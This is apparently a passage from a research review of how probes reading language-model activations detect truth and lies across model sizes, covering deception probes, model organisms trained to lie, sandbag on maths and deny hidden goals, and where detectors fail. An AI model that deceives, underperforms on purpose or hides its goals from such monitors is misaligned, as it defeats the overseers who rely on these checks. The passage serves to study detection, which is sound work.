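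*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that when features overlap heavily in a toy model, the loss falls in inverse proportion to width. Real language models come close, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 instead of 1. However, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a matching exponent doesn't show that overlap causes the improvement throughout the network. The loss also measures next-word prediction, so the match isn't evidence about how models encode truth in particular.

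### Parameters, facts or data?

Comparing particular models helps separate these explanations. In the table, "negation" is the number of the six topics on which Bao and colleagues' probes transferred from affirmative to negated statements. "Axis" is the AUROC of Vicidomini's single truth axis on CounterFact.

| Models compared | Main difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | size | negation: 0 and 4 |
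| Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | training | negation: 0 and 4 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B | size and training | negation: 4 and 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | training | axis: 0.831 and 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | size and training, with equal know-rates | axis: 0.792 and 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-2-1B | model family, with similar know-rates | axis: 0.792 and 0.616 |

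In the Llama rows, size and training each improve transfer to negated statements, and better or longer training can make up for having fewer parameters. These rows don't show how much of the training effect comes from the amount of text and how much from its quality, since both changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Results from the Qwen models point more specifically to the facts a model has learned as the explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has the same number of layers and the same width as Qwen2.5-3B, but received further training on code. It completes 63 of 200 factual prompts correctly, compared with 76 for Qwen2.5-3B and 64 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its truth axis performs more like that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which knows about as many of the facts, than that of Qwen2.5-3B, which shares its architecture. The full probe shows the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.848 for the Coder model, 0.854 for Qwen2.5-1.5B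 and 0.882 for Qwen2.5-3B. These differences are small for a test with 250 pairs, and they come from a single family. OLMo-2-1B, like Phi-2 earlier, is an exception across families. It knows about as many of the facts as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but even a full probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.644 on it.

Learning more facts also can't explain the results on negation. Bao and colleagues used the same facts in affirmative and negated form, and a model that knows Paris is in France has all the information it needs to judge "Paris is not in France". The improvement on negated statements fits better with the idea that larger models have more abstract features. Cleaner separation on obscure facts and better transfer to negated statements may therefore have different causes, even though both tend to appear as models get larger.

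Researchers could use Pythia's saved training snapshots to test directly whether larger models encode truth more linearly because they have learned more facts. They could pair an early snapshot of a large model with a late snapshot of a small one that completes the same facts correctly, and fit probes at every layer of both. If the probes separated true from false statements equally well in both models, the facts learned would explain the trend. If they still worked better in the larger model, its extra width or depth would have to be part of the reason.

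## Where the trend flattens or reverses

Probe performance can level off or fall as model size increases without any change in how the models encode truth. The test may be too easy to show further gains, or the probe may have learned something from its training data that doesn't carry over to new text. Researchers can distinguish these cases from a real change in the model by making the test harder or retraining the probe.

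| Cause of the flat or falling curve | On harder statements | With a probe trained on more varied data | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is too easy | Larger models pull ahead | Little changes | Plain text in Gemma 3 |
| The encoding has stopped improving | The curve stays flat | The curve stays flat | Transfer to sycophantic answers in Llama |
| The probe's training data are too narrow | The fall remains | The fall disappears | Changes of style in Gemma 3 |
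| The model has lost the signal | The fall remains | The fall remains | An error signal in Pythia |

### Easy tests and real plateaus

AUROC becomes insensitive near 1.0. Suppose that a probe's scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Raising d from 1 to 2 lifts the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.92, but raising it from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 0.998 to 0.9998. A test with a few hundred statements can't detect a difference that small. Statements about well-known cities have this problem, since probes approach 100% accuracy on them even in small models.

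A real plateau would be a flat curve well below the highest possible score. The best candidate comes from Ying and colleagues, whose probes for ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of both the 8- and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern by lowering the highest possible score. If a share q of the answers labelled as lies are in fact honest, even a perfect lie detector can only rank them at random against the other honest answers, so its AUROC can't exceed

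(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

Labeling errors seem unlikely to explain a score of 0.74, because about half of the lie labels would have to be wrong. But two model sizes are too few to establish a plateau.

### Gemma 3 and changes of style

The sharpest fall with size appears in probes for deception rather than truth. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested the instruct versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) tells the model either to answer factual questions honestly or to give false answers on purpose. At every layer, Kumar fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the last token of each answer. On plain text, the best layer had an AUROC between 0.998 and 1.000 at all four sizes, too close to the maximum to show a trend.

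Kumar then tested the probes on eight other styles: pirate speech, Shakespearean English, childlike language, academic prose, slang, robotic language, poetry and sarcasm. For the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, Kumar also trained new probes on plain text plus four of the styles and tested them on the remaining four. The table gives mean AUROCs.

| Training text | Test text | 4 billion | 27 billion |
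|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Plain and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Plain and four styles | Four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

When trained only on plain text, the probe for the larger model did no better than chance. Adding four other styles to the probe's training data restored almost all of its accuracy, even on styles it had not been trained on. Kumar concludes that the reversal comes from the probe's narrow training data rather than from model size. If the larger model had lost the signal, a linear probe could not have detected it with any training data.

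### How much the recovery explains

The recovery shows that the 27-billion-parameter model still encodes the signal, but it doesn't explain why the same narrow training data did more harm in that model than in the smaller one. A cue specific to plain prose might be more prominent in the larger model, just as the order of two numbers is more prominent than truth in Llama-2-13B. Wider activations might also give the probe more ways to fit such cues.

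The choice of layer could matter too. On plain text, the best layer was 33 of 34 in the 4-billion-parameter model but 27 of 62 in the 27-billion-parameter model. When scores are this close to 1.0, tiny differences decide which layer counts as best. If Kumar used the same layers for the style test, that test compared a layer near the end of the smaller model with one near the middle of the larger model.

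An average of 0.485 over eight styles could mean that the probe is at chance on every style, or that it ranks the answers correctly in some styles and backwards in others.

A more serious problem is that the labels record the instruction in the system prompt, not whether the model followed it. Models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie, so 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not be deceptive. By the formula above, a probe that responded only to false answers could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.80 to 0.86. The actual probes exceeded 0.99 on plain text, so they must respond at least partly to the instruction to lie. The recovery may therefore show only that the larger model represents this instruction similarly across styles, which is weaker evidence about truth.

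More varied styles may not fix every failure either. Kumar also found poor transfer between different kinds of deception, including role-play and examples from MASK, a benchmark in which a model's answer contradicts its own estimate of the truth. To check whether a badly chosen layer was the cause, Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target data. This lowered the AUROC by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter model, leaving gaps of 0.336 and 0.425. The gap is wider in the larger model, and the style experiment doesn't show whether training on more kinds of deception would close it.

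Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. A classifier that used only the first principal component had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.66, 0.80 and 0.67, from the smallest model to the largest, while one that used five components exceeded 0.90 at every size. But the ordinary logistic regression also scores activations along a single direction, and it was nearly perfect on plain text. So the result shows that deception is not the direction in which the activations vary most, but not that a probe needs several directions, at least within one dataset.

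Other work also suggests that a deception probe's performance depends on its training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions researchers give the model when collecting training examples explain 70% of a probe's performance. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests that the directions a probe weights most tend to encode surface features of its training data. Its method uses a language model to select the principal components that seem to concern deception in general. Restricting the probe to those components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the best possible choice of components on reports about insider trading, but 25% on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose.

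Deception probes do not always get worse with size either. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports favourable scaling in models with up to 405 billion parameters, though changes in the data affect those detectors too.

### Irregularities in Llama-2-70B

The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, breaks the pattern of the smaller ones. In the copying experiments of Marks and Tegmark, it does not gather information about Spanish translations at the full stop. Yet probes trained on number comparisons classify the translations equally well in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The information is still readable near the end of the statement, but the largest model seems to rely on other positions to produce its answer. The identical scores could therefore mean that the test is too easy, or that any improvement occurred at other tokens. Probes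 at several token positions could distinguish these possibilities.

The other irregularity is that the mass-mean probe trained on city statements and their negations classified other statements poorly in the 70-billion-parameter model. A mass-mean probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on number comparisons worked well in the same model. Yet the first probe's direction was the best of all the truth directions at switching the model's verdicts from false to true, with an effect of 0.81.

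In the toy example with European and other cities, geography likewise made the mass-mean direction misclassify half of the statements, but adding that direction still turned a false statement into a true one. If Llama-2-70B has a strong feature that overlaps with the truth direction in the same way, the probe would fail even though the model encodes truth well. A covariance correction based on the test statements could reveal such a feature. This explanation does not yet account for the success of the number comparisons.

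The mass-mean directions also did not consistently influence verdicts more in the larger model. Five of their eight measured effects were smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 13 billion, though four of those five fell by 0.04 or less.

### After the layer where truth is easiest to read

Truth becomes harder to read in the layers after its peak, and the size of this decline affects how much a badly chosen layer worsens the reading. Each layer contains an attention component and a feed-forward component, the multilayer perceptron described earlier. Vicidomini set the output of one or the other to zero in the three layers after the peak, then refitted the truth axis and measured its AUROC on CounterFact.

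| Model | At the peak | Three layers later | Without attention output | Without feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | 0.551 | 0.531 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.740 | 0.593 | 0.847 |
| Granite 1B | 0.662 | 0.607 | 0.562 | 0.682 |
| Granite 3B | 0.682 | 0.570 | 0.581 | 0.701 |

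Removing the feed-forward output made truth easier to read in all six of these models and in three others, while removing the attention output usually made it harder. Attention therefore seems to carry the truth signal forward, while the feed-forward components seem to partly overwrite it. The feed-forward components may also change the signal's direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing their output raised the AUROC to 0.815 on a refitted axis but only to 0.757 on the axis fitted to the unmodified model.

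After measuring four models, Vicidomini described this contest as changing with size, but measurements of ten models showed no ordering by parameter count. Vicidomini adds that 250 pairs are too few to settle the question. Most of the differences that seemed to count were between 0.038 and 0.055, close to the minimum of 0.03 for treating an effect as real, given a sampling error of about 0.022.

Comparisons within families are no clearer. The drop in AUROC over the three layers shrinks with size in Qwen2.5 (from 0.081 to 0.038) and Llama 3.2 (from 0.140 to 0.045), but doubles in Granite (from 0.055 to 0.112). Three layers are also a larger share of a smaller model (19% of Llama-3.2-1B but 11% of Llama-3.2-3B). That difference alone could explain some of the apparent benefit of size in Llama.

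### An error signal that some models lose

Pythia provides the best evidence that a larger model can lose a signal that a smaller one has, although the signal concerns prediction errors and not truth. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, asked whether activations reveal that a prediction is poor even when the model's own confidence does not. The measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Carmichael first predicted the loss from two simple quantities and took the remainder,

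ε = loss − (α + β·p(max) + γ·‖x‖),

where p(max) is the highest probability that the model gave to any token, ‖x‖ is the length of the activation, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. A linear probe then learned to tell positive remainders from negative ones. Its final score is the rank correlation between its output and the loss, after removing the influence of the same two quantities.

This correction lowered the correlation in GPT-2 from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed an average of 60% of the correlation, so an ordinary error probe mostly detects the model's confidence. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as no signal because probes with random weights or shuffled labels score near or below that level.

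In Pythia, the score was about 0.10 for the 410-million-parameter model and for both 1.4-billion-parameter models, one of which was trained on text with duplicates removed. The six other models, including those with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, scored between 0.21 and 0.38. The score therefore rises from 410 million to 1 billion parameters, falls at 1.4 billion and rises again at 2.8 billion, so a study that compared only two of these sizes could find that the signal improves or worsens with size.

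All three models without the signal have 24 layers and 16 attention heads (parallel units within the attention component), and no other model has this combination. The 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models both had the signal at the earliest point in training that Carmichael measured, and both kept getting better at predicting text. Only the 1-billion-parameter model still had a readable signal at the end, so the 1.4-billion-parameter model lost its readable signal during training. Choosing a different layer did not restore it.

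The number of layers and heads can't be the whole explanation, so training must matter too. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of both, and activations of the same width, but their results differ. Llama's 1-billion-parameter model keeps the signal, while the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models lose it. At 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 scores 2.9 times as high as Llama. In Pythia, the real cause could be another property of the affected models.

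Losing the error signal doesn't necessarily mean that a model encodes truth less well. The loss is high whenever the model gives the next token a low probability, which includes cases where it gives the true continuation a high probability but the text contains a falsehood. Vicidomini's full probe separated true from false CounterFact statements better in Llama-3.2-3B than in the 1-billion-parameter version, whereas Carmichael found the opposite for the error signal at the same two sizes.

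The study also shows that too little probe training data can look like a loss of signal. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score stayed near the detection limit with fewer than 450 training tokens per activation dimension and reached its normal level only above 600. Repeated runs below that threshold agreed closely, so small error bars did not show that the data was sufficient. If researchers train every probe on the same number of examples, a wider model has fewer examples per probe weight and may appear to have a weaker signal. Carmichael ruled out this explanation for the affected Pythia and Llama models by using much more data.

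Where the signal survives, it can help catch errors that a check of the model's confidence misses. In question answering, a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of these errors while flagging 20% of the answers.

### Truthful answers are a different measure

A model can encode that a common misconception is false and still repeat it, because people often write it. Larger models may therefore give less truthful answers even while they encode truth better. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Adil Amin compared TruthfulQA scores with scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Across eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, TruthfulQA scores fell as HellaSwag scores rose, with a correlation of −0.989. In Llama, Falcon and OPT models above 7 billion parameters, the correlation exceeded 0.78.

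Within each model family, Amin divided the change in TruthfulQA score between neighbouring sizes by the change in HellaSwag score. A negative ratio means that truthfulness falls as the HellaSwag score improves. The table shows the size at which the ratio becomes positive.

| Family | Models | Size at which the ratio turns positive |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 billion |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 billion |
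| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 billion |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 billion |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 billion |
| Falcon | 3 | 7 billion |
| Phi, Qwen3 | 4 and 5 | positive at every size tested |

The threshold varies almost sixtyfold between families, so parameter count alone doesn't determine it. Amin attributes the results for Phi and Qwen3 to carefully selected training data, but notes that other changes in training between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 could have contributed.

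The correlation of −0.989 doesn't show that better reasoning makes a model less truthful. Both scores change steadily with size in Pythia, and any steadily rising quantity will correlate strongly with any steadily falling one. Amin's significance test shuffles the scores and gives a probability of 0.00004. Eight scores have only 40,320 possible orders, so almost any steady trend would produce a value about that small. The test rules out a chance ordering of unrelated scores, but model size could still drive both.

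The Pythia correlation also fits poorly with a reversal at 3.5 billion parameters. It includes the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and a clear rise in their TruthfulQA scores would have weakened the correlation. The 95% confidence interval for the threshold runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, so the reversal could occur above the size of the largest Pythia model. Falcon's threshold is based on three models, which give only two differences.

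For some of the analysis, Amin sorted the models by whether the ratio was positive, then calculated the correlation within each group. Selecting cases in which the two scores rise together makes a positive correlation likely, which weakens the evidence for the positive correlation in larger models. Differences between families alone don't explain that correlation, though, because it rose from 0.71 to 0.82 when Amin subtracted each family's average.

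Amin suggests that narrow models can't express reasoning and truthfulness in their output at the same time. To support this, Amin divides both scores by the width of the activations, which changes their correlation in Pythia from −0.989 to +0.963. But the division alone can reverse the sign. Suppose one score rises from 30 to 50 and the other falls from 40 to 35 while the width grows tenfold. After division, the first goes from 30 to 5 and the second from 40 to 3.5, so both fall. Amin acknowledges this risk and relies on a further test of Pythia-1B, in which the similarity between activations for reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts fell from 0.725 inside the network to 0.639 at the output. A wider output layer raised it to 0.805.

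These similarities are cosines between average activations for two sets of prompts. Activations in the same model can be similar for many reasons unrelated to truth, so the cosines don't measure how well a model separates true from false. The same limitation applies to Amin's finding that the similarity weakens again in models with 30 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama-2-70B. A direct test would be to fit truth probes to TruthfulQA answers in all eight Pythia models and compare the probes' accuracy with that of the models' own choices.

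## Lie detection from activations in models of different sizes

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model that repeats a misconception may have learned it as true, in which case it isn't lying. When a model does lie, its activations should represent the statement as false even though its text presents it as true, which makes lie detection a natural use for a truth direction. If truth becomes easier to read from activations as models get larger, lies should become easier to detect. This often holds for lies that researchers prompt, but detectors tend to fail on kinds of lie that they weren't trained on.

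### False statements and lies

A lie detector should flag a model's lies but not its honest mistakes, so its training labels have to reflect what the model believes as well as what is true. For example, a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is making an honest mistake if that is what it has learned, but it is lying if it normally answers "Canberra" and has instructions to mislead the user.

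Beliefs are hardest to establish in model organisms, which researchers train to show a behaviour such as lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn to say it by reflex, without any belief, and in either case it would not be lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. When a detector fails on such a model, the reason may be that the model was not lying.

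In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may contain a fact that the model contradicts, the model may give a different answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or its training may have required it to absorb the fact. Only the first kind is visible in the transcript. If two models both deny having a certain hidden goal, one can be lying and the other honest, and a reader couldn't tell which from the text.

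### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Many lie detectors follow a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, each training statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression probe learns to distinguish the two versions using the activations over the response. Training leaves out the response's last five tokens, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the claim true or false. It therefore learns how the instruction affects the model, which need not involve a truth direction.

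The Apollo team reported AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B for several kinds of deception, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. After they corrected the error, the rate on role-playing dialogues fell from 96% to 73.2%.

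The error is in the threshold. A response's score is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed, which gives long responses more weight.

In an invented example, 95 long responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and 5 short ones have 5 tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 25 of the 9,525 tokens score above 0, so the pooled threshold is 0. All five short responses exceed it, making the false-positive rate 5% instead of 1%. The published threshold must also have been too low, because correcting it reduced the number of lies caught. This error doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

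The same kind of probe did much worse on a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, ranging from 0.374 for lies about known facts under pressure to 0.984 for a game in which the model has to convince its opponent. The score for deliberate underperformance was 0.518. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the smaller model's activations did contain the information needed to detect the lies, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction for some of them.

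Matching the training instructions to the type of lie raised the mean to 0.797. The researchers picked the best match after seeing the results, so this is an upper bound on realistic performance. The choice of instructions explained about 70% of the variation in performance in Gemma-2-9B and mattered just as much in Llama-3.3-70B.

### Gains within a dataset and failures between datasets

When the training and test examples come from the same source, larger models usually give better results. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on five model families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured the error

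E = 1 − AUROC.

On truth judgement, the error in the seven Qwen2.5 models followed a power law, so multiplying model size by a given factor always divides the error by the same amount. For example, if the error halved with every tenfold increase in size, AUROC would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 and then to 0.975. AUROC can therefore seem to plateau even while the error keeps falling by the same proportion.

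Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found a similar trend for deceptive arguments. They asked four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, to argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions. A linear probe then classified each argument from its last token. Accuracy was at chance for the models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% for the larger non-reasoning models, and exceeded 90% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

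Differences in the arguments may explain part of this trend. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, but some weak examples may have remained. A small model may also not know the right answer, in which case its argument for a wrong one isn't a lie.

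They also counted how many directions encode the distinction. After training a probe, they removed its direction from every activation and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the 14-billion-parameter model and the larger reasoning model. Larger models therefore seem to spread the information over more directions. But their activations are also wider, which leaves more room for features that correlate with deception, such as a vague or insistent tone.

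A probe's high accuracy within one dataset is weak evidence of how well it will detect other kinds of lie. In a 2026 test, Apollo's responses from a 70-billion-parameter model were run through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A probe was trained on each of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading and deliberate underperformance) and tested on the other two. The table gives AUROCs for the probes trained on role-playing.

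| Model | Held-out role-playing dialogues | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.863 | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.908 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.936 | 0.157 |

Accuracy on familiar dialogues rises steadily with model size, but the probes rank unfamiliar examples backwards at every size. The mean AUROC across all five models and all 30 transfers between datasets was 0.468. Flipping the sign of the reversed probes would make them useful, but knowing which ones to flip would require labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

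Differences in data format may explain much of the reversal. The role-playing data are free conversations, while the underperformance data are multiple-choice answers. Even with the 1-billion-parameter model, training on the underperformance data gave almost perfect separation, which suggests that these data contain an easy shortcut. The small models were also given lies that another model had written, so their activations may not show what happens when they lie themselves.

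Conversely, probes can appear to transfer perfectly even in a very small model when the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on lies about one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about two others. All the lies followed the same template, so the probes may have detected the template instead of the deception. Boxo and colleagues' probes did no better than chance on Qwen2.5 at this size, so whether a small model's lies are detectable depends heavily on the test. Narrow training data also caused the Gemma 3 probes to fail on new writing styles, and truth probes transferred poorly to sycophantic lies in both small and large Llama models.

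### Prompted lies in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each question again, both with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction that led the model to lie. The lie-inducing instructions included pressure, role-play and direct orders, and half of them also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged. The test set has about 5,000 responses, produced with 64 instructions to be honest and 64 lie-inducing instructions.

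They compared four detectors:

- The *Apollo probe* is the design described above.
- The *Did-You-Lie probe* asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its "yes" or "no". Its training examples come from models that told the truth, lied and confessed, or lied and denied it.
- The *unrelated-questions classifier* asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
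- The *chain-of-thought judge* is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including any reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. It doesn't see the instruction to lie.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, and chance is 0.5. All four detectors tended to have higher balanced accuracy on models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests. The rank correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

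These correlations are with capability rather than size, and the two often diverge. The table shows some of the results, grouped by model family.

| Model | Capability index | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
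| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion) | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Within a family, the Apollo probe usually does better on larger models, but Qwen3-32B is a clear exception. The Did-You-Lie probe does worst on the largest Gemma 4 model. All the detectors do better on the newer Qwen3.5-4B than on Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters, except the judge, which does equally well on both. Both activation probes do about as well on the trillion-parameter Kimi model as on Llama-3.3-70B. Training matters a great deal, and across families parameter count is a poor guide to how easily a probe can detect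 lies.

A simpler explanation for the judge's trend is that most of the more capable models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives the judge much more to read. The judge's four lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60, were on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes out its reasoning first.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. A model playing a role might sincerely adopt the character's beliefs, so even a perfect detector might not reach 1.0. Cooney and colleagues therefore use this test mainly to compare detectors, and they separately test lies for which there is better evidence of what the model believes.

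### Models trained to lie

For that test they trained 13 model organisms from Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. Some secretly assume the user is male or female, some deliberately make mistakes on mathematics questions in English, and others have habits such as inventing citations on AI safety. All of them deny the behaviour when asked. To make each one, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected about 2,000 of the model's responses, had another model make small corrections, and trained the original model on the corrected responses without the prompt.

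They also looked for signs of the belief outside the training data. For example, a model that believes the user is female should use the feminine verb form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. On such questions, the gender models built on Qwen3.5 followed the trained belief 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen3.6 did so 78% of the time. On 94% of unfamiliar problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

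The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on these models. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

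The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. Its threshold, set on ordinary text, was in the wrong place for this material. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would put the averages 0.95 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would give a balanced accuracy of

Φ(0.95/2) = 0.68.

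A better threshold could therefore recover some of the loss, but finding it requires examples of those lies. Even then, most of the gap to the prompted results would remain.

The causes differ between detectors. Cooney and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B without the special training, giving it the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still had balanced accuracies close to 0.5, so they failed on this kind of lie with or without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline probably comes from the training.

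The chain-of-thought judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test was biased in its favour. The researchers included a response only if the model's written reasoning, which the judge also reads, clearly showed the hidden belief. This excluded lies that left no trace in the reasoning. The model organisms had also been trained on transcripts that spell out the secret before denying it. The score therefore doesn't show how well the judge would do on a model that also conceals its intentions in its reasoning.

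All 13 models have 27 billion parameters, so this experiment can't show whether trained lies become easier to detect with size. Other results suggest that questions such as "did you lie?" work better on some models than on others. Llama-3.1-8B gave false confessions on 6 of 11 questions about whether it had been trained to underperform in various ways. Llama-3.3-70B did so on 3, and Gemma-3-27B and two OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters did so on none. False confessions were less common in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, but they didn't consistently decrease with size across the five models.

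### Richer probes on the same lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research group FAR.AI, retested seven of these model organisms, all built on Qwen3.6-27B, with more elaborate probes. They assembled 163,016 training transcripts in which any falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Their *axial* probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. After each answer they inserted a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No", which cancels whatever affects both scores equally.

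The researchers added an eighth model organism of their own, and AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. They were 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models and 0.63 on the mathematics model. The mathematics model's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of its hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model may not have been aware of the behaviour before. These results are mostly much better than the medians in the earlier study, which were 0.75 or less.

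The result may not have depended on reading the activations. The median was 0.908 for the axial probe and 0.913 for a baseline that uses only the probabilities the model gives to admitting or denying the lie. A model can deny a lie and still give the admission a noticeably higher probability than an honest model would. The researchers also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, although the probe didn't see the reasoning.

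The probe's detection rate on their own model organism depended heavily on context. The model promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of its denials when a free user asked about the same goal. Perhaps the model doesn't believe it has the goal in that setting, in which case the denial wouldn't be a lie. Even so, a test run only with free users would miss the hidden behaviour.

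The same study compares sizes on a different task, in which a software agent secretly pursues a second goal while doing its assigned work. Every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family, and most exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 on the largest. The wording of the follow-up question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 in Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 in Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters.

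On most of the larger models, linear probes did nearly as well as complex probes. Kimi K3, one of the three largest, was an exception. Its linear probes on the last token, averaged over several layers, had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for small neural networks reading the same activations and 0.98 for probes that read many tokens. This is evidence against the idea that signals of lying become steadily more linear with size, but it comes from a single model.

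### The same words, honest or not

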